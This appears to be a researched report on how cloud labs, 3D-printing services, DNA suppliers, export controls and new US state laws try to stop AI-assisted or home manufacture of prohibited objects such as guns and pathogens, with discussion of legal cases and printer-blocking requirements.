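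Only two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds had basic design faults. In one, a unit conversion error left out most of the ingredients, and no protein formed. But this low error rate covers only the designs that passed a software check. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because the software rejected some before they reached the robots.

The headline of Buntz (2026), *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, is more accurate than Asia Times's claim that the model autonomously designed and ran the experiments. The experiment doesn't measure uplift, because no group of scientists used the same robots without GPT-5. Results jumped midway through, when the team gave the model web access and the paper describing the previous record, but the team also improved two of the ingredients at about that time. The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind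 a Biology Contest* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive has been planning a contest between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models that could provide a human comparison.

Later systems do more of the work themselves, on a smaller scale. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day chemistry campaign in which an AI system raised the yield of a process from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments. Ordinary software handled the repetitive steps and used the language model only to interpret results or change the plan. The system also keeps each decision available for later inspection.

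In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) had an agent write the lab's protocols, a job Ginkgo had kept for its staff. The agent succeeded on the first attempt 97% of the time, but the three labs were simulated, so it never had to deal with real equipment.

Brockmann and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cloud lab customers still needed laboratory experience to plan an experiment and foresee how it might fail, and that working remotely means there are fewer quality checks and mistakes are discovered later. GPT-5 planned useful experiments and noticed unreliable measurements, which weakens the claim that customers need laboratory experience. But people standing next to the machines had to find the cause of those measurements and fix it, which supports the point about working remotely.

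Some customers are now buying the whole lab. According to Chowdhry, in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*, the drug company Novo has ordered one from Ginkgo for its research site in Massachusetts, and the lab can connect to AI agents that write protocols. Novo is an established company with its own controls, but a customer that owns the lab also operates it, so no outside company can question an order.

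### Who checks the order

Manufacturing services publish lists of things they won't make. Most of the items that Shapeways, a 3D printing company, prohibits fall under weapons or obscenity, according to its *Content Policy and Notice Takedown Procedure*. Customers can email staff about a design or an idea before ordering, and anyone can report a model in the company's online shops. An earlier Shapeways announcement banned guns, parts that change how a gun works and realistic replicas, but allowed most knives, swords and costume props.

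Staff may not spot a prohibited item until they have made it. Under older rules described in *Shapeways Terms and Conditions*, the company refunded the customer if it found the problem before printing, but kept both the money and the object if it found the problem afterwards.

Xometry has a firearms policy and a separate export check. If a drawing carries unclear export wording and the customer has not marked the order as controlled, the company puts the order on hold. Xometry's *Drawing discrepancies in ITAR, EAR and CUI* says a responsible person at the customer's company must then give the part's export classification in writing or state that the part is not controlled. This procedure probably catches honest mistakes better than lies, though a prosecutor could use a false written statement as evidence.

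Small firms get difficult requests too. *OUTLAW3D* reports that printing services in Singapore have regularly received requests for gun parts since 2021. Parliament passed a law that year against owning digital gun blueprints without a licence, but it took effect only in July 2025. At least one firm saw fewer requests as that date approached. Midlands3D, a British printing service, says in *Our Policy on 3D Printing Firearms* that it refuses anything it believes to be a weapon component, but admits that it is getting harder to avoid printing one unintentionally.

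Screening is better organised for synthetic DNA, which suppliers make to order from a sequence the customer sends. Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and whether the customer is legitimate. Thermo Fisher, for example, checks all its orders under an industry group's shared protocol, and reserves the right to refuse an order or involve the authorities.

Cloud labs told The Guardian in 2022 that they reviewed every planned experiment and could reject any that looked illegal or dangerous. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, was less reassured, because labs that say they work only with trusted partners also want more customers. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that anyone trying to make a pathogen through a cloud lab would face awkward conversations, because staff ask customers about their protocols and goals. That protection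 is weaker now that not every new customer has to talk to staff.

Most of these checks are not general legal duties.

| Check | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Export licence for controlled goods or technical data | Legal duty |
| Customer's statement about export status | Company procedure that supports compliance with export law |
| Refusal to make guns and weapon parts | Company policy, partly based on laws against making or owning them |
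| Screening of DNA orders in the United States | Condition of selling to federally funded customers, as of April 2025 |
| Screening of DNA orders in Europe | Largely voluntary |
| Review of whole experiments by a cloud lab | Company policy |
| Keeping DNA order records for at least three years | US government recommendation |

The American condition comes from a federal framework that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) explains for suppliers. The framework covers some cloud labs, because a lab that makes and distributes DNA as a service counts as a supplier, according to the Center's *For Customers*. A supplier with no federally funded customers could remain outside the framework. The recommendation on records comes from ASPR, an office of the US health department. In Europe, RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European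 Union* finds that screening is uneven and largely voluntary, which raises the worry that business will move to wherever the rules are weakest.

### When one order is not enough to judge

An operator sees one order, but its purpose may be visible only across several.

In *Question regarding unclear content policy*, a customer asks the printing company i.materialise about two parts for an airsoft gun, which fires plastic pellets for sport. The other companies the customer had found said only that they did not make firearms. The parts did not look like gun parts, and one resembled a tent hinge. A reviewer could have learned almost nothing about that part's purpose from its shape, and a blanket rule could turn away a hobbyist who had openly explained a harmless use.

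Cloud labs have the same problem. Brockmann and colleagues find few warning signs, other than the use of listed pathogens, toxins and chemicals, that would distinguish a weapons programme from ordinary research. A university affiliation is hard to verify, and a state could place orders through a real university. They think identity checks would usually be a bigger obstacle for people without state backing.

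They also stress that while a cloud lab might help such a programme with development and testing, production on a military scale would almost certainly attract attention, and turning an agent into a weapon is a separate problem. A 2025 paper listed on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page surveyed 15 cloud labs and examined how they could help people develop such weapons. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* objects that most of the 15 are private platforms closed to outside customers. Its author worries more about contract research companies, where people do experiments by hand and can take on unusual work that doesn't suit robots.

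Automated labs record every step, which gives investigators far more to examine than a home workshop would, but nobody will examine those records until someone becomes suspicious. Brockmann and colleagues add that many countries require proof of intent to convict an exporter, which may be hard to establish if nobody was involved after the initial instructions.

### Proposals for shared records

One improvement is to check the whole experiment instead of its separate steps. Gault built a prototype at a 2026 hackathon that follows materials through a cloud lab protocol, applies fixed rules and reports which ones the protocol broke. An optional language model can comment, but it can't overrule the rules without the report showing it. Gault proposes adding permanent logs linked to users, which could connect a customer's orders at one lab but not orders placed elsewhere.

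Companies need common rules and some exchange of information to connect orders placed with different suppliers. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* proposes that cloud labs screen DNA and protocols and verify customers under national, and eventually worldwide, standards, so that a refused customer can't simply switch supplier. Harvard's Belfer Center lists proposals for the DNA industry that include universal screening, mandatory reports of customers who fail a legitimacy check, and a central system that uses AI. The few commercial cloud labs could agree on common rules more easily now than after many more have opened. Manufacturing services are harder to organise because there are so many of them, including local print shops.

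Cost is the first obstacle to human review. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each order. The review adds $15, or 38%, to a single $39 protein test. On a $250,000 contract, a full eight-hour day of review adds about 0.2%. Human review is therefore hardest to afford on the cheap orders that open a lab to new customers. A fixed menu limits what the reviewer has to check, and software can do some of the work, but start-ups often have few compliance staff.

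Customers also pay for secrecy. Ginkgo Bioworks' *General Terms & Conditions* (2025) illustrate the confidentiality companies expect, although they cover customers for its equipment and platform rather than cloud lab orders. Ginkgo may share a customer's confidential information only with its own people and contractors who need it, or when a court or government body requires disclosure. When disclosure is required, Ginkgo must give the customer notice and a chance to object. Trade secrets stay protected for as long as they qualify as secrets. Under terms like these, a company that voluntarily sent customers' designs to a shared database could breach its contracts, but it would have a defence if a law required it to report them. This is a reason to legislate, or at least to write contracts that allow limited sharing.

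The privacy objection is harder to answer. The records ASPR recommends keeping include names, addresses, phone numbers and the sequences ordered, and Brockmann and colleagues warn that hackers could target cloud labs' experimental data. A central collection would be a more attractive target than any single company's files. Sharing only refused orders would expose far fewer people, but it would miss a series of orders that each looked innocent. To detect such a series, companies would have to share information about accepted orders, nearly all from customers who had done nothing wrong.

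## How do export controls treat designs, machines and AI output?

Customers who upload a part to Xometry have to declare whether US export rules restrict it. The rules restrict a missile fin but not a shelf bracket, and they cover the drawing of the fin as well as the fin itself. Governments built export controls mainly around physical goods, as Grand-Clément and Reinertsen point out, and the controls suit files less well. They suit files written by an AI system even less, because those files don't exist until the customer asks for them.

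### What counts as an export

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department controls the most sensitive military items through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which include a list of weapons and equipment called the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover less sensitive military items, most ordinary guns, and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses.

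Both sets of rules cover more than objects. The Munitions List includes technical data, which a Justice Department court filing describes as information required to design, make, repair or modify a military item. Commerce controls the "technology" and software needed to produce the goods on its list. State's rules also cover help given to foreigners. The State Department's slides, *DOS Defense Trade Controls*, define a "defense service" as assisting foreign persons with anything from design and manufacture to testing and repair. An American who talks a foreign engineer through a repair may therefore need permission even without sharing a drawing.

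In guidance on gun exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) explained that emailing a controlled file to a foreign national can be an export even if the email never leaves the United States.

Anyone in the world can download a file from a public website, so publishing information on the web can be enough to export it, according to *Fired Up Over Firearms*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The State Department takes this view of technical data and requires approval before anyone posts it. Under the Commerce Department's rules, by contrast, publishing information has usually removed it from control. The definition in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, covers anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as a library book, a conference talk or a page on an open website.

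Commerce has both principled and practical reasons for the exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) cites a long tradition of encouraging the free exchange of ideas, and a law that directs the department to restrict exports only as far as necessary. When the bureau reorganised its gun controls that year, it also dropped a specific control on information about making bayonets, because so many people already knew how to make them that a licence requirement was unlikely to work.

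### Eight years over the Liberator files

The difference between the two departments became important because of the Liberator. On 8 May 2013, days after Defense Distributed published the pistol's files, the State Department wrote to Cody Wilson telling him to take them down. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the department regarded the files as technical data and posting them as an unapproved export. So many people had already downloaded the files that removing them from one site could only slow their spread.

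Defense Distributed sued in April 2015, arguing that the government was violating the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by requiring approval before publication. The trial court refused to let the group post the files while the case continued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed. Its judges reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would delay Defense Distributed, while wrongly allowing them online could never be undone.

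That argument was stronger for designs the group had not yet released than for the Liberator design, which thousands of people already had. The court also postponed the main question of whether the files were protected speech. A dissenting judge objected that the government should not be able to block lawful, unclassified information just by invoking national security.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Analysis of Settlement Agreement Reached in 3D Gun Printing Case*, and the two sides settled on 29 June. The State Department agreed to remove the plans from the Munitions List permanently and to exempt them temporarily in the meantime, according to Export Law Blog. It also agreed to pay $39,581 of Defense Distributed's costs, according to WorldECR's *Defense Distributed wins right to publish gun blueprint online* (2018).

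The settlement reversed the government's position. The State Department had told the courts that releasing the files could harm national security. In the department's *Temporary Modification of Category I of the United States Munitions List* (2018), an official determined that exempting the files was in the interest of US security and foreign policy. Von Sohsten attributes the reversal to the Justice Department, which thought the government would probably lose on free speech and recommended a settlement, as a State Department spokesman later acknowledged.

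The State Department's *Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Approval of Certain Files for Public Release* (2018), a letter to Wilson dated 27 July, was meant to allow him to publish the files. Hours before the planned upload, a federal court in Seattle blocked it at the request of eight states and the District of Columbia. Export Law Blog's *Federal Court Incorrectly Says DDTC Jumped the Gun on Gun Printing Plans* (2018) disagrees with the court's decision.

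The government was already planning to move most non-automatic guns from State's list to Commerce's. Commerce's May 2018 proposal would have applied the ordinary exemption for published information to printable gun files, so anyone could have posted them. Commerce received nearly 3,000 comments on the whole proposal, and many objected to this result. The final rule of January 2020 moved the guns but kept controls on one kind of file. Commerce conceded that printed guns had little military usefulness and based the restriction on other dangers, including trafficking, terrorism and untraceable guns.

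The states went back to court, and on 6 March 2020, three days before the transfer took effect, the Seattle court blocked the part that covered printable files. The files stayed under State's control until the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order. The Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) gives the date of the handover to Commerce as 26 May 2021, just over eight years after the letter to Wilson. Someone who wanted to put a printable gun online still needed the government's permission, but now from Commerce instead of State.

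### The rule for printable gun files today

The special rule, one paragraph of the Commerce regulation on published information, keeps certain firearm files under export control even though they are public. It applies to software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or a frame or receiver, when posted on the internet in an electronic form ready for a machine to use. The bureau covered frames and receivers to match federal gun law.

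The paragraph on printable files has stayed in the regulations through two changes of policy. In 2024 the Biden administration tightened controls on gun exports and created new classification numbers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions on Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024), one covers certain semi-automatic rifles and another covers certain semi-automatic pistols. The paragraph now refers to both. The Trump administration undid nearly all of the 2024 changes in September 2025, after manufacturers estimated that the changes would reduce their sales by hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But the bureau's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) kept the new numbers and did not amend the regulation on published information. The official text was the same in August 2026.

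In practice the rule comes close to a ban. The 2021 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence before posting, allows no exceptions and sets a "policy of denial" for applications, the strictest policy the bureau has. Criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and $1 million for each violation. In 2021, an administrative fine could reach $308,901 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

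The guidance also settles some questions about files that the regulation leaves open. A design file is covered if software can turn it into machine instructions with little or no further work by the user, which matters because people usually share gun designs before that step. A file stays under control however often people have downloaded it, and each new person who posts it needs a separate licence. A website can't avoid the rule by asking visitors to declare that they are American or Canadian, because the person who posts the file has to know that they are.

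The rule does not apply to books and magazines about making guns, or to Americans who exchange files privately within the United States. The bureau argued that a printable file differs from a book because the file can make a machine produce the object. Judges are still deciding when such a file counts as speech, mostly in disputes over state laws.

There is little sign that the rule has kept designs offline. One department or the other has controlled printable gun files almost continuously since 2013, yet Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that publication surged in 2021 and 2022. There might have been even more files without the rule, and some of the people posting them live outside the United States.

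### Which machines need a licence

Governments also control some of the machines. In September 2024 the United States added metal 3D printing to its export controls, along with equipment for quantum computing and advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) cites national security and foreign policy as the reasons. The printing controls cover equipment designed to produce metal or metal-alloy components, and related parts, software and technology, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies* (2024). The bureau later corrected errors in the entry for these printers.

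The rule requires a licence for exports to any country, with an exception for partners that have adopted comparable controls. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) describes this as a new "plurilateral" regime, meaning that a group of like-minded countries runs it without waiting for other countries.

Countries act in a smaller group partly because the older arrangements change slowly. The table, based on Grand-Clément and Reinertsen's account, shows how the main international agreements treat 3D printing.

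| Agreement | Participants | Treatment of 3D printing |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement, on conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 states | Lists certain printers, their lasers and some printing materials; also covers technical data and assistance |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 states | Does not name printing, but can cover equipment specially designed to make listed missile parts |
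| EU Dual-Use Regulation | EU member states | Lists metal-printing equipment and related materials |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 118 states | Covers trade in arms and their parts, however made; does not cover manufacturing or transfers of files |
| UN Programme of Action on small arms | All UN members | Does not name printing; a group of experts is considering how to include it |

The Wassenaar states review their list every year, but they have to agree on changes, and political disputes have blocked some proposals. The EU has adopted a broader list of its own. As lists diverge, a company may need a licence to ship a printer from one country but not from another. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen still think the older regimes are worth keeping as places for governments to exchange information and views.

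None of these lists targets home printers, which mostly work in plastic. The US rule covers metal, and the international lists concentrate on expensive equipment that can make strong, complex parts. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen acknowledge that cheaper printers can also make things for use in war, but those printers fall below the thresholds. Regulators have to avoid blocking legitimate trade, and they can't tell from a machine what its buyer intends to do with it.

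Lower thresholds would probably achieve little. China exports so many 3D printers that an American licence requirement would miss most of the market, and it wouldn't affect printers already in people's homes. Metal-printing systems are more practical to control because they cost far more and have fewer buyers.

A cheap machine that is not on a control list can still come under control through the "catch-all" provisions of Wassenaar and the missile regime. Under Wassenaar's provision, a government can restrict an unlisted item that could help produce weapons of mass destruction, or military equipment in a country under a UN arms embargo. An ordinary printer could therefore need a licence because of where it is going, but only if somebody notices the destination.

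### Printed military equipment

Controls on metal printers make most sense if armed forces and weapons makers depend on the printers. Suckau doubts that they do yet. She quotes a NATO Parliamentary Assembly report that calls 3D printing key to future military capabilities, but finds that public evidence can't support the claim, because manufacturers still make most military items conventionally. Conventional mass production is cheaper for items that armies need in huge quantities, such as standard ammunition.

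Printing parts for repairs is further along. Ships at sea and troops in the field can't always wait for a spare part, and several navies have tested printers on board. The Dutch navy appears to be the only one that has put them on all its ships, and its sailors can choose from a library of approved designs. NATO's support agency is building a platform for armed forces and companies to exchange design files, and has been testing it in Ukraine. The platform is meant to send designs across borders, so export controls have to let some files through quickly while stopping others.

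Some manufacturers that Grand-Clément and Reinertsen discuss hesitate to release design files even to their own military customers, because they fear losing control over what gets made. This commercial secrecy probably slows the spread of such designs as much as some legal controls do, and it costs governments nothing to enforce. But it also makes it hard for regulators to find out what printing is used for, and Suckau thinks this lack of information is holding back regulation.

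Established companies can also get into legal trouble over files. In 2023 the printing company 3D Systems reached a $20 million settlement with the State Department over alleged export violations. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen cite this as a case of sending technical data abroad without permission. A small print shop may not know that a customer's part is military, or that saving its file on a foreign server might count as an export. Countries define these transfers differently, and the guidance they have agreed on isn't binding.

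Grand-Clément and Reinertsen would set controls according to what a part does and what would happen if it failed or someone misused it. A printed air-vent cover and a printed engine part would then be treated differently even if they came from the same machine. This is a sensible way to avoid regulating 3D printing as a whole, but someone has to know what the part is for.

Suckau expects the greatest difficulty to come from people outside the arms industry. In Ukraine, companies and private citizens print parts for the army through a crowdsourced supply network, and sympathisers abroad help with designs. Foreign supporters have helped the resistance in Myanmar in similar ways. A volunteer who emails a drone part's design to a fighter may be exporting military technology, depending on the part and on where the volunteer lives. Export controls were never designed for extremists who print guns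 at home, whom Suckau treats as a separate problem of domestic security and, more fundamentally, of ideology.

### When an AI writes the design

The Commerce regulation on published information and the bureau's 2021 answers about printable guns are the closest thing to official guidance on AI-generated gun files, but neither mentions AI, and the answers predate ChatGPT. Officials wrote these rules with human designers in mind, so the conclusions below about applying them to a text-to-CAD system or a chatbot are interpretations that no court has confirmed.

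The paragraph on printable guns applies based on what a file can do and whether someone has posted it, regardless of who or what drew the shape. A person who posts an AI-generated file for a gun frame needs a licence, just as if they had drawn it themselves.

A design that an AI gives a user in a private conversation is harder to classify. The special paragraph doesn't seem to apply, because the design hasn't been posted. The closest comparison in the guidance is a gun file sent by email, which the bureau treats under its ordinary export rules. The design doesn't look like published information either, because only one person has received it. An AI company could reply that its service is open to everyone, like a library. But a library's books exist before anyone asks for them, whereas the AI produces the design on request and may give the next customer a different one.

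If a chatbot repeats a passage from a public textbook, the exemption for published information should normally apply. Most useful answers, however, fall between copying a textbook and inventing a part. A model might combine dozens of public facts into a design that nobody has published, and the regulation gives no simple test for when the combination becomes something new. Under Commerce's rules, a design for a controlled part other than a gun may need a licence if it is sent privately to one foreign customer, but would usually be exempt if it appeared in a public journal.

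The identity of the exporter depends on who sends what to whom.

| Situation | Probable position under US rules |
|---|---|
| An American at home asks an American service for a design and keeps it | No export |
| A user posts an AI-generated file for a printable gun frame | The user needs a licence |
| An American service sends a new design for a controlled part to a user abroad | An export, most likely by the company |
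| An American user forwards a controlled design to a factory abroad | An export by the user |
| Someone abroad creates a design on their own computer with an open-weight model | No export when the model creates the design |

The third case is the most disputable. The company's servers send the file, which makes the company the natural exporter, but it could argue that the user caused the transfer and that it only provided a tool. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen say that it is already unclear how export rules apply to some IT providers and to cloud storage. An AI company has a weaker argument than a storage provider, because its own system produces the design instead of just storing a customer's file.

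In the fourth case, a gun manufacturer asked about sending its design files to a factory in Germany, and the bureau confirmed that this would require a licence. The answer does not depend on how the manufacturer got the design.

With an open-weight model, the only transfer happens when the user downloads the model, perhaps months before asking it for anything. If the developer posted the model publicly, the exemption for published software and technology would normally cover that download. The paragraph on printable guns is unlikely to change this, because a printer cannot make a gun directly from a language model. Export controls on designs therefore have the least effect on open-weight models, whose developers also have the least control over how they are used.

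Export controls can also cover advice. A chatbot that helps a foreign user work out why a part keeps failing is giving the sort of assistance that the State Department calls a defense service, even if it never produces a file. If the part belongs to something on the Munitions List, such as a missile, the company running the chatbot could need approval. Troubleshooting may be more valuable than drawings, so rules that covered only drawings would leave a serious gap. But the State Department's slides describe agreements between named companies, with a registered applicant and identified foreign partners, and a chat service has no comparable arrangement with anonymous users.

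On one reading of the bureau's guidance, the company could face an administrative fine for transferring a design that none of its staff knew about. The several kinds of violation it lists include acting "with knowledge of a violation" and doing something the regulations prohibit, and the guidance does not mention knowledge for the second. A criminal case would be much harder to bring, and many countries require proof of intent.

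Suppose a service answers a million design requests a year, and one answer in 100,000 gives a foreign user a controlled design without a licence. Those ten violations could bring fines of up to about $3.1 million at the 2021 rate. The bureau could seek less than the maximum, and it would first have to find out about the designs. Still, the company would have good reason to screen its outputs and learn where its users are. Location alone wouldn't be enough, because an export can also happen when a foreign national inside the United States receives the file.

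The first row of the table matters most for homemade guns. Someone in Ohio who asks an American chatbot for a pistol design and prints it at home has exported nothing. When the Commerce and State departments issued new gun rules in January 2020, they said that making or owning a printed gun inside the country was outside their authority and a matter for domestic law.

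## Can laws and printers stop prohibited objects from being made?

Laws can make it riskier and harder to make a prohibited object at home, but they probably can't stop a determined person. Lawmakers can regulate the person who makes a gun, the kit of parts, the digital file or the machine. Rules on kits and files have led to years of lawsuits in the United States. Rules on machines are newer. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could force 3D printers to detect gun parts and refuse to print them, although no printer has to do so yet.

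### The person who makes the gun

US federal law generally lets people who may own a gun make one at home for their own use, without a licence or serial number. But conversion devices count as machine guns, a separate law bans guns that metal detectors can't pick up, and a convicted felon who prints a gun commits a crime by having it.

Some states go further. Eleven generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require them to have serial numbers, according to an Everytown count reported in the Associated Press story *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026). The other 33 have neither rule. New York's 2026 budget law also made it a felony to make a ghost gun, an unfinished frame or receiver, a silencer or a "major component" of a gun, according to Barros Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

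In Britain, nobody may make a gun without official authority, and printing one counts as making it. The EU's firearms directive requires member states to license gun manufacturers and to have guns marked, whatever the production method. Americans are still arguing about whether hobbyists may make guns, a question that hardly arises in Europe. But Britain had more cases than any other country in Veilleux-Lepage's study of right-wing extremists. A ban lets police arrest someone before a shooting, but they still have to find out that the person is printing guns.

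### The kit

Kit makers argued that a nearly finished frame was not yet a firearm under federal law, so customers could buy one without a background check. ATF responded with a rule in 2022. It requires companies that sell kits or partly finished frames to get a licence, put serial numbers on their products and run background checks on buyers, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

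Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in Fort Worth, Texas, found the rule unlawful, but the Supreme Court overturned his decision by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The case was about whether the Gun Control Act of 1968 allowed ATF to issue the rule. The Court decided that the Act covers at least some kits because the word "weapon" can describe "unfinished objects when their intended function is clear", just as most people would call a flat-pack table a table before it is assembled.

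The justices did not consider whether the rule was constitutional. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and Defense Distributed, which sells some of the affected products, took that question back to O'Connor. On 17 August 2026 he ruled in *Defense Distributed v. Blanche* that parts of the rule violate the Constitution.

The judge's first reason was that the rule interferes with a Second Amendment right to make and repair guns for personal use by restricting access to the components. His second was that the rule is too vague to satisfy due process under the Fifth Amendment. For example, an unfinished part can count as a firearm if someone could "readily" convert it, and he thought such terms gave people too little notice of where the line was (Schwaar, 2026, *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means*).

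O'Connor relied heavily on history, writing that making one's own guns was "common and indeed foundational to establishing our Nation". Eric Tirschwell of Everytown Law replied that nobody has a constitutional right to buy or sell an untraceable kit without a background check. His reply addresses sales rather than the right to make guns that O'Connor describes, and a buyer who passes the check can still get the kit and build the gun. A higher court would therefore have to decide whether the check burdens gun making or is an ordinary condition on sales.

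The ruling protects few people for now. Schwaar explains that it bars the government from enforcing the two provisions against Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation, and the foundation's current and future members, but only for certain unfinished frames and kit products that Defense Distributed sells. More buyers can gain protection by joining the foundation, but the list of products is fixed. ATF can still enforce the rule against other companies, and state laws on kits remain in force.

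Tirschwell expected the Justice Department, which had defended the rule in court, to appeal promptly. It is unclear whether the department appealed before the usual 60-day deadline in mid-October. ATF may change the rule anyway. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) in the *VanDerStok* case that spring, the agency said it planned to take action, apparently to amend the rule.

Whatever happens in court, the kit rule has little effect on people who print a frame from scratch, because they never buy a kit.

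### The file

Several states restrict the files used to print guns. New Jersey's 2018 law restricts giving unlicensed people in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, receiver, magazine or other component. A 2022 amendment made this a more serious crime, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. New York now makes it a felony to distribute or sell such code without gunsmith and federal firearms licences. In California, state and local government lawyers can sue distributors for civil penalties, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026).

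Whether these laws survive may depend on whether a gun file is speech. People who share the files compare sharing them to publishing a book, but the Commerce Department rejected that comparison for printable files. The comparison fits some files better than others. For example, a shelf bracket's CAD file, with the designer's notes, can teach another designer how the part works, while its G-code is useful mainly to a machine.

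On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, unanimously rejected Defense Distributed's argument that all computer code is protected speech. The judges distinguished expressive code, which communicates ideas to people, from purely functional code, which only makes a machine perform a task. They compared functional code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as tools even though they contain a lot of information.

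To classify a particular piece of code, courts must now consider five factors, which von Sohsten lists:

- how technical the code is
- how people use it
- who is communicating, and with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

Even if code passes this test, a judge still has to decide whether the First Amendment protects it from the particular restriction.

The Third Circuit didn't apply the test to the gun files. According to the opinion, reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Application for Extension* (2026), the company uses the phrase "digital firearms information" for many kinds of file. The company did not explain in its complaint how people used the code, who interacted with it or what it communicated beyond its mechanical function, so the court upheld the dismissal.

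New Jersey's law remains in force, but the court did not decide that gun files are unprotected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. No federal appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment allows a state to ban gun files. The Fifth Circuit avoided a similar question in the State Department dispute in 2016.

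AI-generated files may be harder to defend as speech. If someone describes a part to an AI system and sends the result straight to a printer, the code seems purely functional because the only person involved may never look at it. A designer who publishes an AI-generated file with an explanation of how it works has a better claim that the file is speech. The five factors could support either outcome, and this part of the argument is untested.

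The Supreme Court could take up the issue. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on 10 August, asks when the First Amendment covers code. It also asks the justices to resolve a disagreement between the Third and Fifth Circuits over whether the case belonged in New Jersey or Texas.

New Jersey initially waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), and the Court had not decided by 2 December whether to hear the case. The Court rejects most petitions, and could take this one only to settle where the case belonged.

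### The machine

New York was the first state to require blocking technology, which is software in or around a printer that blocks objects it identifies as prohibited. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 27 May 2026, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. Printers sold in the state will have to compare each design with a library of gun parts and block any that are too similar. An expert panel will recommend standards for the software. The requirement is due to begin in 2029, but the panel can delay it by finding that the technology isn't feasible yet.

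The legislature dropped one of the original bill's strictest provisions, a requirement that every 3D printer and CNC machine be sold and delivered face to face. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomes the change in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) because the provision would have made the machines much harder to get in rural areas.

California's AB 2047 changed as it moved through the legislature. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* describes an earlier version with fixed deadlines. Manufacturers would have had to swear that each model complied, and the state would have published a list of approved printers. From March 2029, anyone selling an unlisted model would have faced a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. That version also made it a crime to disable a printer's gun-blocking software to make guns, which set it apart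 from efforts in Washington and Colorado.

Lawmakers removed the fixed deadlines and the new crime before the Assembly gave the bill final approval by 60 votes to 18 on 31 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026). The bill became law on 26 September. The law now depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for industry.

By July 2027 the California Department of Justice must start checking every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If so, the department has 24 months to issue minimum performance requirements for printers sold in the state.

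| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| Who judges feasibility | An expert panel | In effect ASTM, by publishing a standard or not |
| When the sales requirement begins | 2029, unless the panel delays it | After ASTM publishes a standard and the state issues its requirements |
| If the technology isn't ready | The panel can postpone the requirement | The state can stop checking if ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029 |

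If the department found an ASTM standard in July 2027, the department's requirements would be due by July 2029. If ASTM published a standard just before the 2029 cut-off, the requirements might not arrive until 2031. Manufacturers would then get some time to comply, according to Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026).

The two states deal differently with doubt about the technology. New York's requirement takes effect unless the experts postpone it, while California's will probably never take effect unless ASTM acts. Printer companies can help write ASTM standards, which should make a standard more practical but also gives companies that oppose the law a chance to slow it down.

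California's law does not apply to existing machines, according to *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026). It also exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and the state can add other exemptions. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that the August amendments extended the law to industrial machines, though Everytown describes it as covering consumer printers. The official summary doesn't mention CNC machines, which can also make gun parts.

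### How software could recognise a gun part

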